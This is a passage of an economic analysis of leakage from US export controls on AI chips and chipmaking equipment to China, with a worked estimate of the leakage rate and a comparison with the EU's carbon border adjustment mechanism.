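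Third countries' sales can fall sharply when most suppliers act together, as they did with Russia. In the Joint Research Centre study, third countries' exports to Russia fell by about 93% for the controlled chips and by over 99% for the controlled equipment. Bonnet and colleagues caution that much of this is probably due to the sanctions that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which many of the main suppliers joined. The US controls on China began without those suppliers.

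### When other countries sell less

American controls can also reduce third countries' sales, as happened with Taiwan. Bonnet and colleagues attribute the Taiwanese decline to Taiwan's close ties with American chip companies, which supply its technology and buy its output. Hayakawa finds no significant change in Taiwan's main category of chip exports. However, he finds that South Korean memory chip exports to China fell 39% after the US tightened the Foreign Direct Product Rule in 2020, and a further 31% after October 2022.

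Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura (2024), in *Supply Chain Decoupling*, measured the effect of US controls on Japanese exports to China. Bonnet and colleagues say the study found a significant fall in exports of high-end semiconductors after the United States listed Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. Hayakawa, who worked on the study, describes the affected goods as advanced products used in making smartphones, in a customs category for phones and network equipment. His account is probably more reliable, and it reduces the conflict with the Joint Research Centre's findings, which cover different products. He adds that the research also found an increase in Japanese exports of chipmaking inputs after the United States listed SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

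ERIA's *East Asian economies resist decoupling*, an article drawing on the same research, explains the Huawei result. The 2020 controls slowed Huawei's production in China, which reduced Japanese exports. A phone needs a processor and many other parts, so a company that cannot get the processor stops ordering the other parts. Economists call such goods complements. When a denied good and a foreign good are complements, a control reduces foreign sales, which lowers leakage. Chipmaking machines can also be complements, since a production line that lacks an essential American tool has less use for Japanese tools.

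Caution can also lead firms in third countries to sell less to China. Hayakawa and Ito, in *The Collateral Damage of US Export Control Regulations*, found that Huawei's main Japanese suppliers reduced their exports to China in 2020, compared with other firms in their industries. The suppliers later sold more in Japan and elsewhere in Asia. The response was strongest among suppliers that spent heavily on research.

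National export totals can hide shifts in sales from one buyer to another. *The impact of US export controls on firms' export behavior* (Jinji, Ito and Matsuura, 2025) uses Japanese customs records that identify the buyers. Japanese firms sold much less to Chinese companies on the US Entity List, but more to Chinese companies that were not on it. The listed companies went without the goods if the unlisted companies used them themselves, but if the unlisted companies passed them on to listed companies, the listing leaked inside China while Japan's total exports barely changed.

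### Re-routed goods and rented computing

Goods can also reach China through a neighbouring country. Bonnet and colleagues looked for this in exports to the ten Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN. US exports of controlled products to these countries did not change significantly. Third countries' equipment exports to them rose by about 36%, roughly half the increase in their exports to China in the same calculation. Some of those machines may have gone on to China, but the study did not track them, and Southeast Asia was also building its own chip factories.

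These figures reveal little about smuggled AI chips, since the study's codes leave out the category that Hayakawa uses for graphics processors.

For overseas computing, the available figure is still Reuters' very rough estimate of billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips. For diverted chips, the best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to ABC News, it is also suspected of sending advanced Nvidia chips to China illegally. Calculating a leakage rate would require measuring both overseas computing and diverted chips in units of computing capacity, and counting a chip only once if Chinese customers first rented it in Malaysia and later received it in China.

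## China's own industry and a worked chip leakage rate

Few foreign companies can legally replace the advanced AI chips that American firms may not sell to China, so China has to make many of the replacements itself. Huawei and its Chinese competitors now make hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Only the part of that output that the controls caused counts as leakage.

### How denial can create supply

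An export control gives domestic manufacturers customers who would otherwise have bought a better foreign product. Before the controls, Nvidia had 90% of China's AI chip market according to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*, and about 95% according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). A Chinese company building a chip factory then had to expect Nvidia to keep most of the customers. Now Huawei can collect orders before it makes the chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others led Huawei to expect about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

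Scarcity also lets Chinese chipmakers charge more for weaker chips than they otherwise could. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at an assumed price of $20,000, with Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000. The B300 does low-precision arithmetic 6.75 times as fast, which is about 3.4 times the speed per dollar. If Chinese buyers could choose freely, Huawei would have to cut its price or lose many of them. But the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei's disadvantage is smaller for tasks that mainly involve moving data.

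Factories also improve with practice. A factory's yield is the share of its dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) that work. In a simple model, it equals e^(−d × A), where d is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, the yield would be only 12% for a die of 800 square millimetres and 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres, which is about the size of each of the two dies in an Ascend 950. If practice halved the defect rate, the yield of the smaller die would rise from 35% to 59%, and the factory would get two thirds more working dies from the same number of wafers.

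Software improves with use too. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's because even Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. Developers who have no alternative to Huawei's chips will find more such faults, which Huawei can then fix. Chinese toolmakers may benefit in the same way, because the country's chip industry is under growing pressure to use domestic machines in commercial production, according to American Affairs.

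Governments can speed this up with subsidies. In *How Denial Funds the Capacity it is Meant to Block*, a briefing from the trade monitor Global Trade Alert, Martín Espejo (2026) counted restrictions on China by the United States and its partners, and Chinese subsidies for the same industries, from 2017 to May 2026. Each marked tightening came before a visible increase in subsidies, although Martín Espejo says this does not prove causation. The pattern is also weak evidence because both counts are cumulative and never fall, so even unrelated policies would seem to rise together. Many measures are dated only by year, which makes it hard to tell whether the restriction or the subsidy came first.

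Induced innovation therefore tends to increase chip leakage, whereas it usually reduces carbon leakage. The new industry may even grow beyond the original demand. CEPA cites Turkey, which developed its own drones after the United States refused to sell it any, and now competes with American manufacturers.

### Do targeted firms innovate more?

The best evidence that they do comes from an older control. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a US rule of June 2007 that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 of them before the rule took effect. The paper could therefore compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the removed ones.

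The targeted firms increased their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, relative to the comparison group. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods responded more strongly, filing over four times as many patent applications related to those goods. The targeted firms' imports of the goods fell by about 90% from the United States and by 55% from the world overall, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the loss. Officials had considered foreign availability when they shortened the list, so the goods that remained may have been unusually hard to buy elsewhere. The patent applications show that firms were trying to develop replacements, but do not establish whether they succeeded.

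Studies disagree about whether companies do more research and innovate more after being put on the Entity List. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that listing raised research intensity by 16.58% in the following year. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found that patent applications and research spending both rose, and Anwar and colleagues also found more innovation. But *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in research spending, and Cao and colleagues found that listed firms produced fewer and lower-quality patents.

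Part of the disagreement may come from what the studies measure. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing cut a firm's revenue by 58%, its employment by 33% and its assets by 36%, but did not significantly affect the measures that predict a firm's survival. If, for example, a firm's revenue falls by half and it cuts research spending by 40%, that spending rises by a fifth as a share of revenue. The firms also differ, and in Cao and colleagues' study the whole decline in patents came from Chinese firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

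The evidence on suppliers is more consistent, and suppliers matter more for leakage because they would make the replacements. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patents in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found more innovation among listed firms' Chinese suppliers and competitors, led by state-owned companies. Hayakawa and Yang also provide better evidence on subsidies than the Global Trade Alert chart. They matched sanctioned firms with similar unsanctioned ones and found that firms under the stricter licensing policy received more government financial support.

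### How many AI chips China makes

Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, the latter equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in H100 equivalents. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei's output is about 1–2% of US production.

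Forecasters have underestimated Huawei's output before. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), had described that number as a very aggressive assumption and twice the highest public estimate at the time. Even on that assumption, CFR expected Huawei's computing power to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's output was growing faster.

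The quality gap comes largely from manufacturing. SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does with the process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Huawei partly compensates by linking thousands of chips into one system, though Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well this works.

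The tightest limit on volume is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI divides Huawei's expected output for 2026 by the memory each chip uses:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

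About a third of these chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of it before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly from a low base. If Huawei had to get all its high-bandwidth memory from them and used no slower substitutes, its output in 2028 would be about 1 million H100-equivalents, hardly more than in 2026.

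Computing dies are probably a looser constraint. SemiAnalysis (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. That would be enough for tens of millions of Huawei dies a year if SMIC made nothing else, but it does make other things. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that it could not keep up with demand, even as it moved the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters.

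Other Chinese chip designers compete with Huawei for the same factories and memory. Alibaba, for example, announced a new AI chip in September that its chief executive called the most powerful in China, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The November 2026 rule limits the use of foreign factories, which may add to this competition. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame are working with domestic suppliers.

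These bottlenecks limit leakage for now. While memory is scarce, another order for Huawei chips mostly makes buyers wait longer, so the elasticity of Chinese supply is low. But the order also gives memory makers a reason to build factories, which can raise output several years later.

### What China would have built anyway

China's leaders wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. CSIS points out that reducing dependence on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment was official policy before the United States began expanding its controls in April 2018. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software that year, before the United States put the company on the Entity List. The worldwide boom in AI would also have increased demand for Chinese chips under any American policy.

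The controls have prompted some import substitution that is not leakage. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese companies have bought more domestic chips since 2022, especially older types, partly as a hedge against future restrictions. Foreign firms could still legally sell many of those older types to China.

The controls also have opposing effects on Chinese AI chip output. The ban on Nvidia's best chips increases demand for Huawei's, while the restrictions on machines, memory and foreign factories reduce the number Huawei can make. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 used dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. According to Epoch AI, Huawei evaded the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company. This suggests Huawei might well make more chips if it could buy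 foreign parts freely. But if the United States lifted every control, many of Huawei's customers could return to Nvidia, so Huawei's output could rise or fall.

### A chip leakage rate for 2026

The calculation starts by assuming that American firms would have sold China 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 without the controls. This illustrative figure is about 17% of Nvidia's estimated output. It is in line with ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates that China can use roughly an eighth of the world's AI computing capacity even with the controls.

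The next step is to subtract the chips that the United States allowed, since they do not count as denied supply. At an illustrative $25,000 each, the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales amounts to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, counting each H200 as one. Another 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Subtracting both leaves 3.3 million H100-equivalents.

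Some of the replacement supply is American chips that reach Chinese users by other routes. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 312,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000. An illustrative figure of 300,000 for 2026 is close to that median.

Rented computing is harder to count. According to Kok and colleagues, the Institute for Progress projected that Chinese firms would have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad by the end of 2026. That total includes capacity built up over several years, whereas the other figures each cover a single year. The calculation should include only capacity that Chinese firms added in 2026 and would have imported if they could. This example uses another illustrative 300,000 for that amount.

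The last item is Chinese production. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI chip output, so Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents imply a total of about 1.1 million. If we assume for illustration that China made 100,000 in 2022, its output has grown by about 1 million.

| Item | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| US sales to China without controls | 4.0 |
| Less licensed sales | −0.1 |
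| Less chips awaiting Chinese approval | −0.6 |
| **Supply denied** | **3.3** |
| Smuggled chips | 0.3 |
| Rented capacity added because of the controls | 0.3 |
| Growth in Chinese output since 2022 | 1.0 |

If the controls caused none of the growth in Chinese output, replacement supply is 0.6 million and the leakage rate is 18%. If they caused half, the rate is 33%, and if they caused all of it, the rate is 48%. The answer also depends on the guess about American sales:

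| US sales without controls | None of the growth | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 46% | 85% | 123% |
| 4 million | 18% | 33% | 48% |
| 6 million | 11% | 21% | 30% |

One way to choose among the columns is to use Nvidia's old market share. If American firms had sold 4 million H100-equivalents and kept 90% of the market, their rivals would have sold about 0.4 million. Chinese output of 1.1 million would then be 0.7 million higher than it would have been without the controls, a leakage rate of 39%. This probably attributes too much to the controls, since China's industrial policy aimed to reduce Nvidia's share anyway.

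The rate could also be lower than the first column shows, because that column leaves out any reduction in Chinese output caused by the controls. Suppose that Chinese firms with free access to TSMC and Korean memory would have made 2 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The controls would then have cut their output by 0.9 million, more than the 0.6 million from smuggling and renting, and the rate would be −9%. Studying the chip ban alone would give a different rate from studying all the controls together, because removing only the ban would leave Chinese factories short of machines and memory.

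Like total processing performance, H100-equivalents leave out memory and software. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia's H20 has only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H200 but is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models because of its high memory bandwidth. A leakage rate for training new models could therefore differ considerably from one for running existing ones. Huawei chips may also perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest because their software is weak.

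### Why leakage could fall and then rise

Over a longer period, American output matters as much as Chinese output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If China would still have bought 17% of them without the controls, and the US government licenses no sales, the controls deny China about 17 million. Suppose smuggling and renting together add 1 million a year, an illustrative figure that allows for a larger market and stricter enforcement.

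The table below bases Chinese output on Epoch AI's estimate of 1 million H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2028 and the middle of its optimistic range of 12–18 million for 2030. It leaves out the small output of 2022 and other Chinese makers' production in the later years, and holds American sales to China at their 2028 level.

| Year | Supply denied (millions) | None of the growth | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
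| 2026 | 3.3 | 18% | 33% | 48% |
| 2028 | 17 | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| 2030 | 17 | 6% | 50% | 94% |

Leakage falls at first because Nvidia's output grows several times over while a memory shortage keeps Chinese output flat. It then rises sharply if new Chinese memory factories open on schedule. Demand for Chinese chips could not raise output much in 2026, but it would have helped to pay for the factories that raise output later. Similarly, a carbon price may cause little leakage until firms build new plants abroad.

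The 2030 figures are a scenario, not a forecast. Epoch AI's range depends on an 18-fold increase in the wafers that Chinese factories devote to high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei made only 3 million H100-equivalents in 2030, even the last column would show 24%. If Nvidia's output doubled again after 2028 and China's potential purchases doubled with it, Huawei's 15 million would give 47% instead of 94%. If China would have built this industry even without the controls, it would also have bought fewer American chips by 2030, so the first column overstates the supply that the controls denied.

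A rate for one late year also leaves out what the controls achieved earlier. If half of the growth is attributed to the controls, the rate is 50% in 2030 but 30% over the three years in the table combined. The cumulative rate is more relevant if Washington wants to delay China during a critical period, and the 2030 rate if it wants to keep China dependent on American chips.

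## Border carbon adjustment and its possible counterparts for chips

A border carbon adjustment charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods, at the rate domestic producers pay. Some versions also refund the carbon price to exporters. In an earlier example, a carbon price of €50 per tonne turned a domestic steel mill's €40 cost advantage over a foreign mill into a €60 disadvantage. If the foreign mill also emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, a border charge adds €100 to the price of its steel and restores the domestic mill's €40 advantage.

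The EU was the first to adopt a border carbon charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), and importers have been liable for it since January 2026. The United States cannot simply copy it to stop leakage from chip controls, because a border charge applies to goods that enter the regulated market, and the chips that replace American ones in China never reach the United States.

### The charge on a tonne of steel

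The charge depends on a product's embedded emissions, the carbon dioxide released in making it. *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* (Clausing, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) gives averages of 2.4 tonnes per tonne of steel for blast furnaces and 0.9 tonnes for electric arc furnaces, which mostly melt scrap. These averages include emissions from generating electricity, which the EU charge leaves out for steel.

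An importer must buy one certificate for each tonne of emissions charged. According to the European Commission's *First CBAM certificate price is now available* (2026), the price for each quarter of 2026 is the average auction price of EU carbon permits. It was €75.36 in the first quarter and, according to Crane's *SKDM'de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro* (2026), €82.32 in the third.

Importers get two deductions. One is for any carbon price already paid where the steel was made. The other reflects the free permits that European mills still receive, since importers would otherwise pay for emissions that their European rivals may release for nothing. Smith (2026), in *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, gives the formula:

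charge = (embedded emissions − benchmark × CBAM factor) × certificate price − carbon price paid abroad

The benchmark is a standard for emissions per tonne of product, and the CBAM factor is the share of that benchmark still covered by free permits for European producers. Suppose a certificate costs €80, the operator of a foreign blast furnace has paid €10 for each tonne emitted, and free permits cover 1.2 tonnes.

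| Per tonne of steel | With free permits | After free permits end |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded emissions | 2.4 tonnes | 2.4 tonnes |
| Less deduction for free permits | −1.2 tonnes | 0 |
| Emissions charged | 1.2 tonnes | 2.4 tonnes |
| Cost at €80 a tonne | €96 | €192 |
| Less carbon price paid abroad | −€24 | −€24 |
| **Charge due** | **€72** | **€168** |

The credit for foreign carbon prices gives other governments a reason to adopt their own. If the exporter's government raised its carbon price from €10 to €80, it would collect the €168 itself. The exporter would pay the same total on steel sold to Europe, but more on steel sold elsewhere.

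Importers who can't document a plant's emissions must use default values, which include a mark-up. Smith reports that the charge on Indian hot-rolled coil in the first quarter of 2026 would have been €254.13 a tonne using default values, and perhaps a fifth of that using actual emissions. At €75.36 a certificate, the higher charge implies 3.4 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel after the deduction for free permits, which is still well above the blast furnace average. Most exporters therefore have a strong reason to measure their emissions.

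### How much leakage a border charge stops in models

*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) collected 310 leakage estimates from 25 modelling studies dating from 2004 to 2012. The mean leakage rate was 14% without a border adjustment and 6% with one. At these rates, if a coalition cut its own emissions by 100 million tonnes, the adjustment would increase the global cut from 86 to 94 million tonnes.

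Those means combine studies with different assumptions, so Branger and Quirion also compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether they included a border adjustment. The adjustment reduced leakage in every pair, usually by 1–15 percentage points. In a regression that held other assumptions constant, the reduction was 6 points. Extending the adjustment to every sector reduced leakage more than any other design feature in the same regression.

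The later review by Chen and colleagues found that anti-leakage measures reduced leakage by roughly 9 points. The two reviews cover different studies, and the later result is not specific to border charges, so the difference between 6 and 9 points means little.

In theory, a border charge can backfire. Branger and Quirion cite a model by Michael Jakob and colleagues in which the charge shifts production in foreign countries from relatively clean export industries to dirtier ones that serve those countries' home markets. None of the 25 studies produced this result, but they are all simulations, and importers have not yet paid for any CBAM certificates.

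### Lost exports and cheaper fuel

A charge on imports does not help exporters, so outside Europe the domestic mill in the opening example is still €60 more expensive than its rival. Misch and Wingender found that nearly all the leakage they measured came from lost exports. *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements* (Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method.

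Their trade model covers 131 manufacturing industries in the EU and 56 other countries. They raise the EU's carbon price from $15 to $105 a tonne, roughly its increase between 2018 and 2023, and leave other countries' policies unchanged. Without a border adjustment, emissions abroad rise by about one tonne for every three that the EU cuts. Lost exports cause 70% of this leakage and additional imports 30%, so even a perfect charge on imports would not prevent most of it.

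A rebate for exporters could stop the remaining leakage, but World Trade Organization rules forbid export subsidies. A full refund of the carbon price would also remove a firm's reason to cut emissions from the goods it exports. A payment per tonne of steel, whatever the plant emits, would preserve that reason but still conflict with the ban on export subsidies.

Leakage through fuel prices would also remain. Suppose a carbon price causes 20% leakage, 12 points through fuel prices and 8 through lost sales. An adjustment that restored every lost sale would still leave 12%. To reduce leakage further, it would have to push foreign production below its original level. That may explain the negative leakage rates in some of the studies Branger and Quirion reviewed.

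### Resource shuffling

An exporter can also reduce the charge without reducing emissions. Suppose a foreign steelmaker supplies Europe from a blast furnace and its home market from an electric arc furnace. When the charge begins, the company swaps the two. At €80 per tonne of emissions, the charge on each tonne of steel falls from €192 to €72, but both furnaces run as before. Economists call this resource shuffling, which means sending the compliant part of existing output to the regulated market and the rest elsewhere.

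Shuffling is easiest for a country that sells only a small share of its output to Europe. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder 2026), published by the climate think tank Sandbag, estimates that Chinese goods would incur €1,385 million a year in charges by 2034 if they had average Chinese emissions. If China sent its cleanest products instead, the charges would fall to €303 million, and higher European prices would more than cover them, for a net gain of €147 million a year. These steel exports are only 0.8% of China's flat steel production, and one new low-carbon plant could supply almost all of them.

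Some of that saving could come with a real cut in emissions. Emissions fall if European demand leads to a clean plant replacing a blast furnace, but not if steel from an existing clean plant is simply redirected to Europe. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, expects world markets to split into clean and dirty goods at first, with no immediate fall in emissions, but expects a stronger push towards cleaner production later.

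Regulators find shuffling hard to prevent because an exporter can do it while reporting every tonne truthfully. *CBAM extension to downstream products* (Delivorias 2026), a European Parliament briefing, describes a proposed power to demand evidence that goods came from the declared plant. The proposal also counts rearranging a supply chain to obtain lower default values as circumvention. These rules would help against false declarations and artificial routes, but they would not stop a clean mill from selling to Europe while its former customers buy from a dirty one.

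Clausing and colleagues allow for redirected sales in a model of aluminium and steel, built on data from nearly every plant in the world. In their simulation, the EU and the UK tax carbon and impose a border charge on imports. Foreign producers send more of their output to unregulated markets, which lowers prices there and raises them in Europe. Even so, the border charge reduces the rise in emissions abroad by about a third. It also reduces European producers' profit losses from the carbon price by up to 15%.

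### A tariff that needs no foreign emissions data

A charge based on embedded emissions requires data from every foreign plant that sells to Europe, and a company that knows its emissions better than the regulator has a reason to understate them. To avoid this problem, Campolmi and colleagues propose a "leakage border adjustment mechanism" (LBAM), which sets a tariff on each product that returns imports to the level they would have had without the increase in the EU's carbon price.

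The tariff formula uses four numbers for each industry: the share of EU spending that goes to EU producers, the elasticity of EU import demand, the elasticity of foreign export supply, and the effect of energy use on output. None requires information about emissions abroad. An equivalent formula gives the export subsidy that would undo the carbon price's effect on EU exports.

The table compares these tariffs with the EU's charge before any extension and with an ideal version that covers every manufactured import.

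| Policy alongside the higher carbon price | Average change in EU imports | Average tariff added | Fall in global emissions | Change in EU welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No border adjustment | +11% | 0 | 0.85% | −$25 billion |
| Existing CBAM coverage | +10% | 0.3% | 0.87% | −$23 billion |
| LBAM tariffs | 0 | 1.3% | 0.97% | −$15 billion |
| LBAM tariffs and export subsidies | 0 | 1.3% | 1.28% | −$4 billion |
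| CBAM on all manufacturing | −8% | 8.3% | 1.43% | +$29 billion |

The all-industry CBAM cuts emissions most because it taxes all the carbon in imports, including carbon that foreign plants would have emitted under any European policy. It therefore goes beyond stopping leakage, pushing imports below their original level and imposing large losses on trading partners. The welfare calculation values each tonne of avoided emissions at $178 and credits the whole global benefit to the EU, which favours the policies that cut emissions more.

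LBAM tariffs would make shuffling pointless, because steel from a clean mill would face the same tariff as steel from a dirty one. But a foreign mill would gain nothing in Europe by becoming cleaner. The proposal also relies on elasticities instead of emissions data, and these are uncertain too, with estimates for demand ranging from 1.3 to 18 across industries. The model holds the number of firms fixed, so it offers little evidence about relocation.

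By these estimates, the existing CBAM prevents only about 5% of the leakage, compared with about a third in Clausing and colleagues' study. The estimates differ mainly because Campolmi and colleagues count leakage from all 131 industries, most of which the charge doesn't cover, while Clausing and colleagues study two metals that it covers. Clausing and colleagues also assume that the charge includes emissions from electricity, which the EU currently leaves out for both metals, so a third is probably too high for the actual charge, even in those industries.

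### The EU's charge in 2026

CBAM covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. They now owe certificates for covered goods imported since January 2026, but *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026) reports that sales will not begin until 1 February 2027. Companies that import no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year are exempt.

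The limited coverage creates a new kind of leakage. An importer pays for the carbon in a steel sheet but not in a steel cabinet. European cabinet makers pay more for steel than their foreign competitors, so they have a reason to move cutting and welding abroad. *Reforming Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* (2026), by CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, lists this narrow scope as one of three main weaknesses of the current design, along with circumvention and the lack of help for exporters.

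On 1 December 2026, the EU's member governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 such "downstream" products from January 2028. The Commission had proposed 180. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) gives three criteria for choosing them:

- Carbon costs make up at least 5% of the product's total cost. At €80 a tonne, a product that costs €1,000 would need about 0.6 tonnes of embedded emissions.
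- Imports supply at least 10% of the EU market.
- Making the product causes at least 150,000 tonnes of emissions.

The extension would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion. Parliament and the member governments must still formally adopt it.

The deal also gives the Commission more power to counter harmful resource shuffling, according to *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (Silva, 2026). The same article describes an "emergency brake" that could temporarily exempt a product if its price stays 62% above the five-year average import price for six months. Parliament had rejected the brake in September. Companies investing in clean steel, hydrogen and fertilisers had also opposed it, arguing that an exemption would make their investments riskier.

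Neder (2026) notes in *EU ETS amendments* that the Commission's July 2026 review of the carbon market would increase the free allocation of permits, which CBAM was supposed to replace. European producers would receive more free permits and importers would get a larger deduction from their CBAM charge, so both groups would have less reason to cut emissions.

### Complaints of protectionism

Many trading partners regard CBAM as a trade barrier. In 2025 the BRICS group, whose ten members include China, India and Brazil, rejected such charges as "unilateral, punitive and discriminatory protectionist measures". Several countries have also raised the issue repeatedly at the World Trade Organization. The downstream extension is likely to prompt more objections. IISD's *EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism Is Set to Get Bigger* reports that the Commission's original list would have covered a further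 €18 billion a year of Chinese exports, more than from any other country.

The models give this complaint some support. Branger and Quirion found that border adjustments shift part of the cost of climate policy to countries outside the coalition. In five of the studies they reviewed, border adjustments raised heavy industry's output inside the coalition above what it would have been without any climate policy.

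The harm to poorer countries is less clear. Clausing and colleagues found that aluminium and steel plants in lower-income countries are not systematically dirtier than those in richer ones, and that some could gain. Mozambique, for example, makes aluminium mainly with hydropower, though this helps only if the charge includes emissions from electricity.

Two weeks before the deal, the Centre for European Reform's *Where extending the EU’s carbon border adjustment mechanism does* argued that extending the mechanism made sense for goods whose European makers use a lot of carbon-intensive material. Some of the other proposed products contain little such material or are already mostly imported, so a charge on them would raise prices and add paperwork while preventing hardly any leakage. Carmakers, parts suppliers and farm machinery makers asked for a gradual introduction because they lack reliable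 emissions data for complex products and would have to use default values.

*Proposed CBAM reforms serving industrial lobbies need climate refocus* (2025), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, warns that CBAM could become a tool of trade protection unless it replaces free permits. The present formula guards against double protection by giving importers a deduction that matches the free permits, but this weakens the carbon price for everyone.

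### Why there is no import to charge for chips

When a Japanese company sells China a machine that American companies are barred from selling there, the machine does not pass through American customs. Neither does a Huawei chip sold in China in place of an Nvidia chip. Both sales resemble the leakage through lost exports that CBAM does not address, because the replacement goes to a customer outside the regulated market.

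Even an export rebate has no direct equivalent for chips, since a lower price can't recover a sale that the law forbids. A remedy for chip leakage must therefore act on something other than price, such as the technology a foreign supplier uses, the supplier's own government, or the market for Chinese chips. The table compares three such measures with financial support for American firms.

| Measure | What it acts on | Leak it can reduce | Leak it leaves open |
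|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Direct Product Rule | US technology in foreign production | Sales by foreign firms that depend on that technology | Sales by firms that no longer need it, and much Chinese production |
| Matching allied controls | Sales from allied countries | Allied firms' sales, and Chinese production that needs allied machines or parts | Sales from other countries, and production with Chinese equipment |
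| Tariffs on goods containing Chinese chips | US demand for Chinese chips | Growth in Chinese chipmaking that depends on exports | Chips that China buys from abroad or makes for its own use |
| Support for affected US firms | Lost revenue | None directly | All replacement supply |

None of these measures stops smuggling. Stopping it depends on enforcement, and renting chips abroad needs its own rule, like the one the United States issued in November 2026.

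### Reaching foreign suppliers

The EU can charge foreign steelmakers because they want access to its market. The Foreign Direct Product Rule relies instead on foreign firms' need for American technology. It is most effective where that need is greatest, as in the Taiwanese and South Korean factories that make the most advanced chips. It is weaker against a toolmaker that can replace its American parts, and each extension of the rule gives toolmakers more reason to do so. It also depends on suppliers knowing who their customer is, as Huawei showed when it bought TSMC wafers through another company. Washington has little power to enforce the rule inside China.

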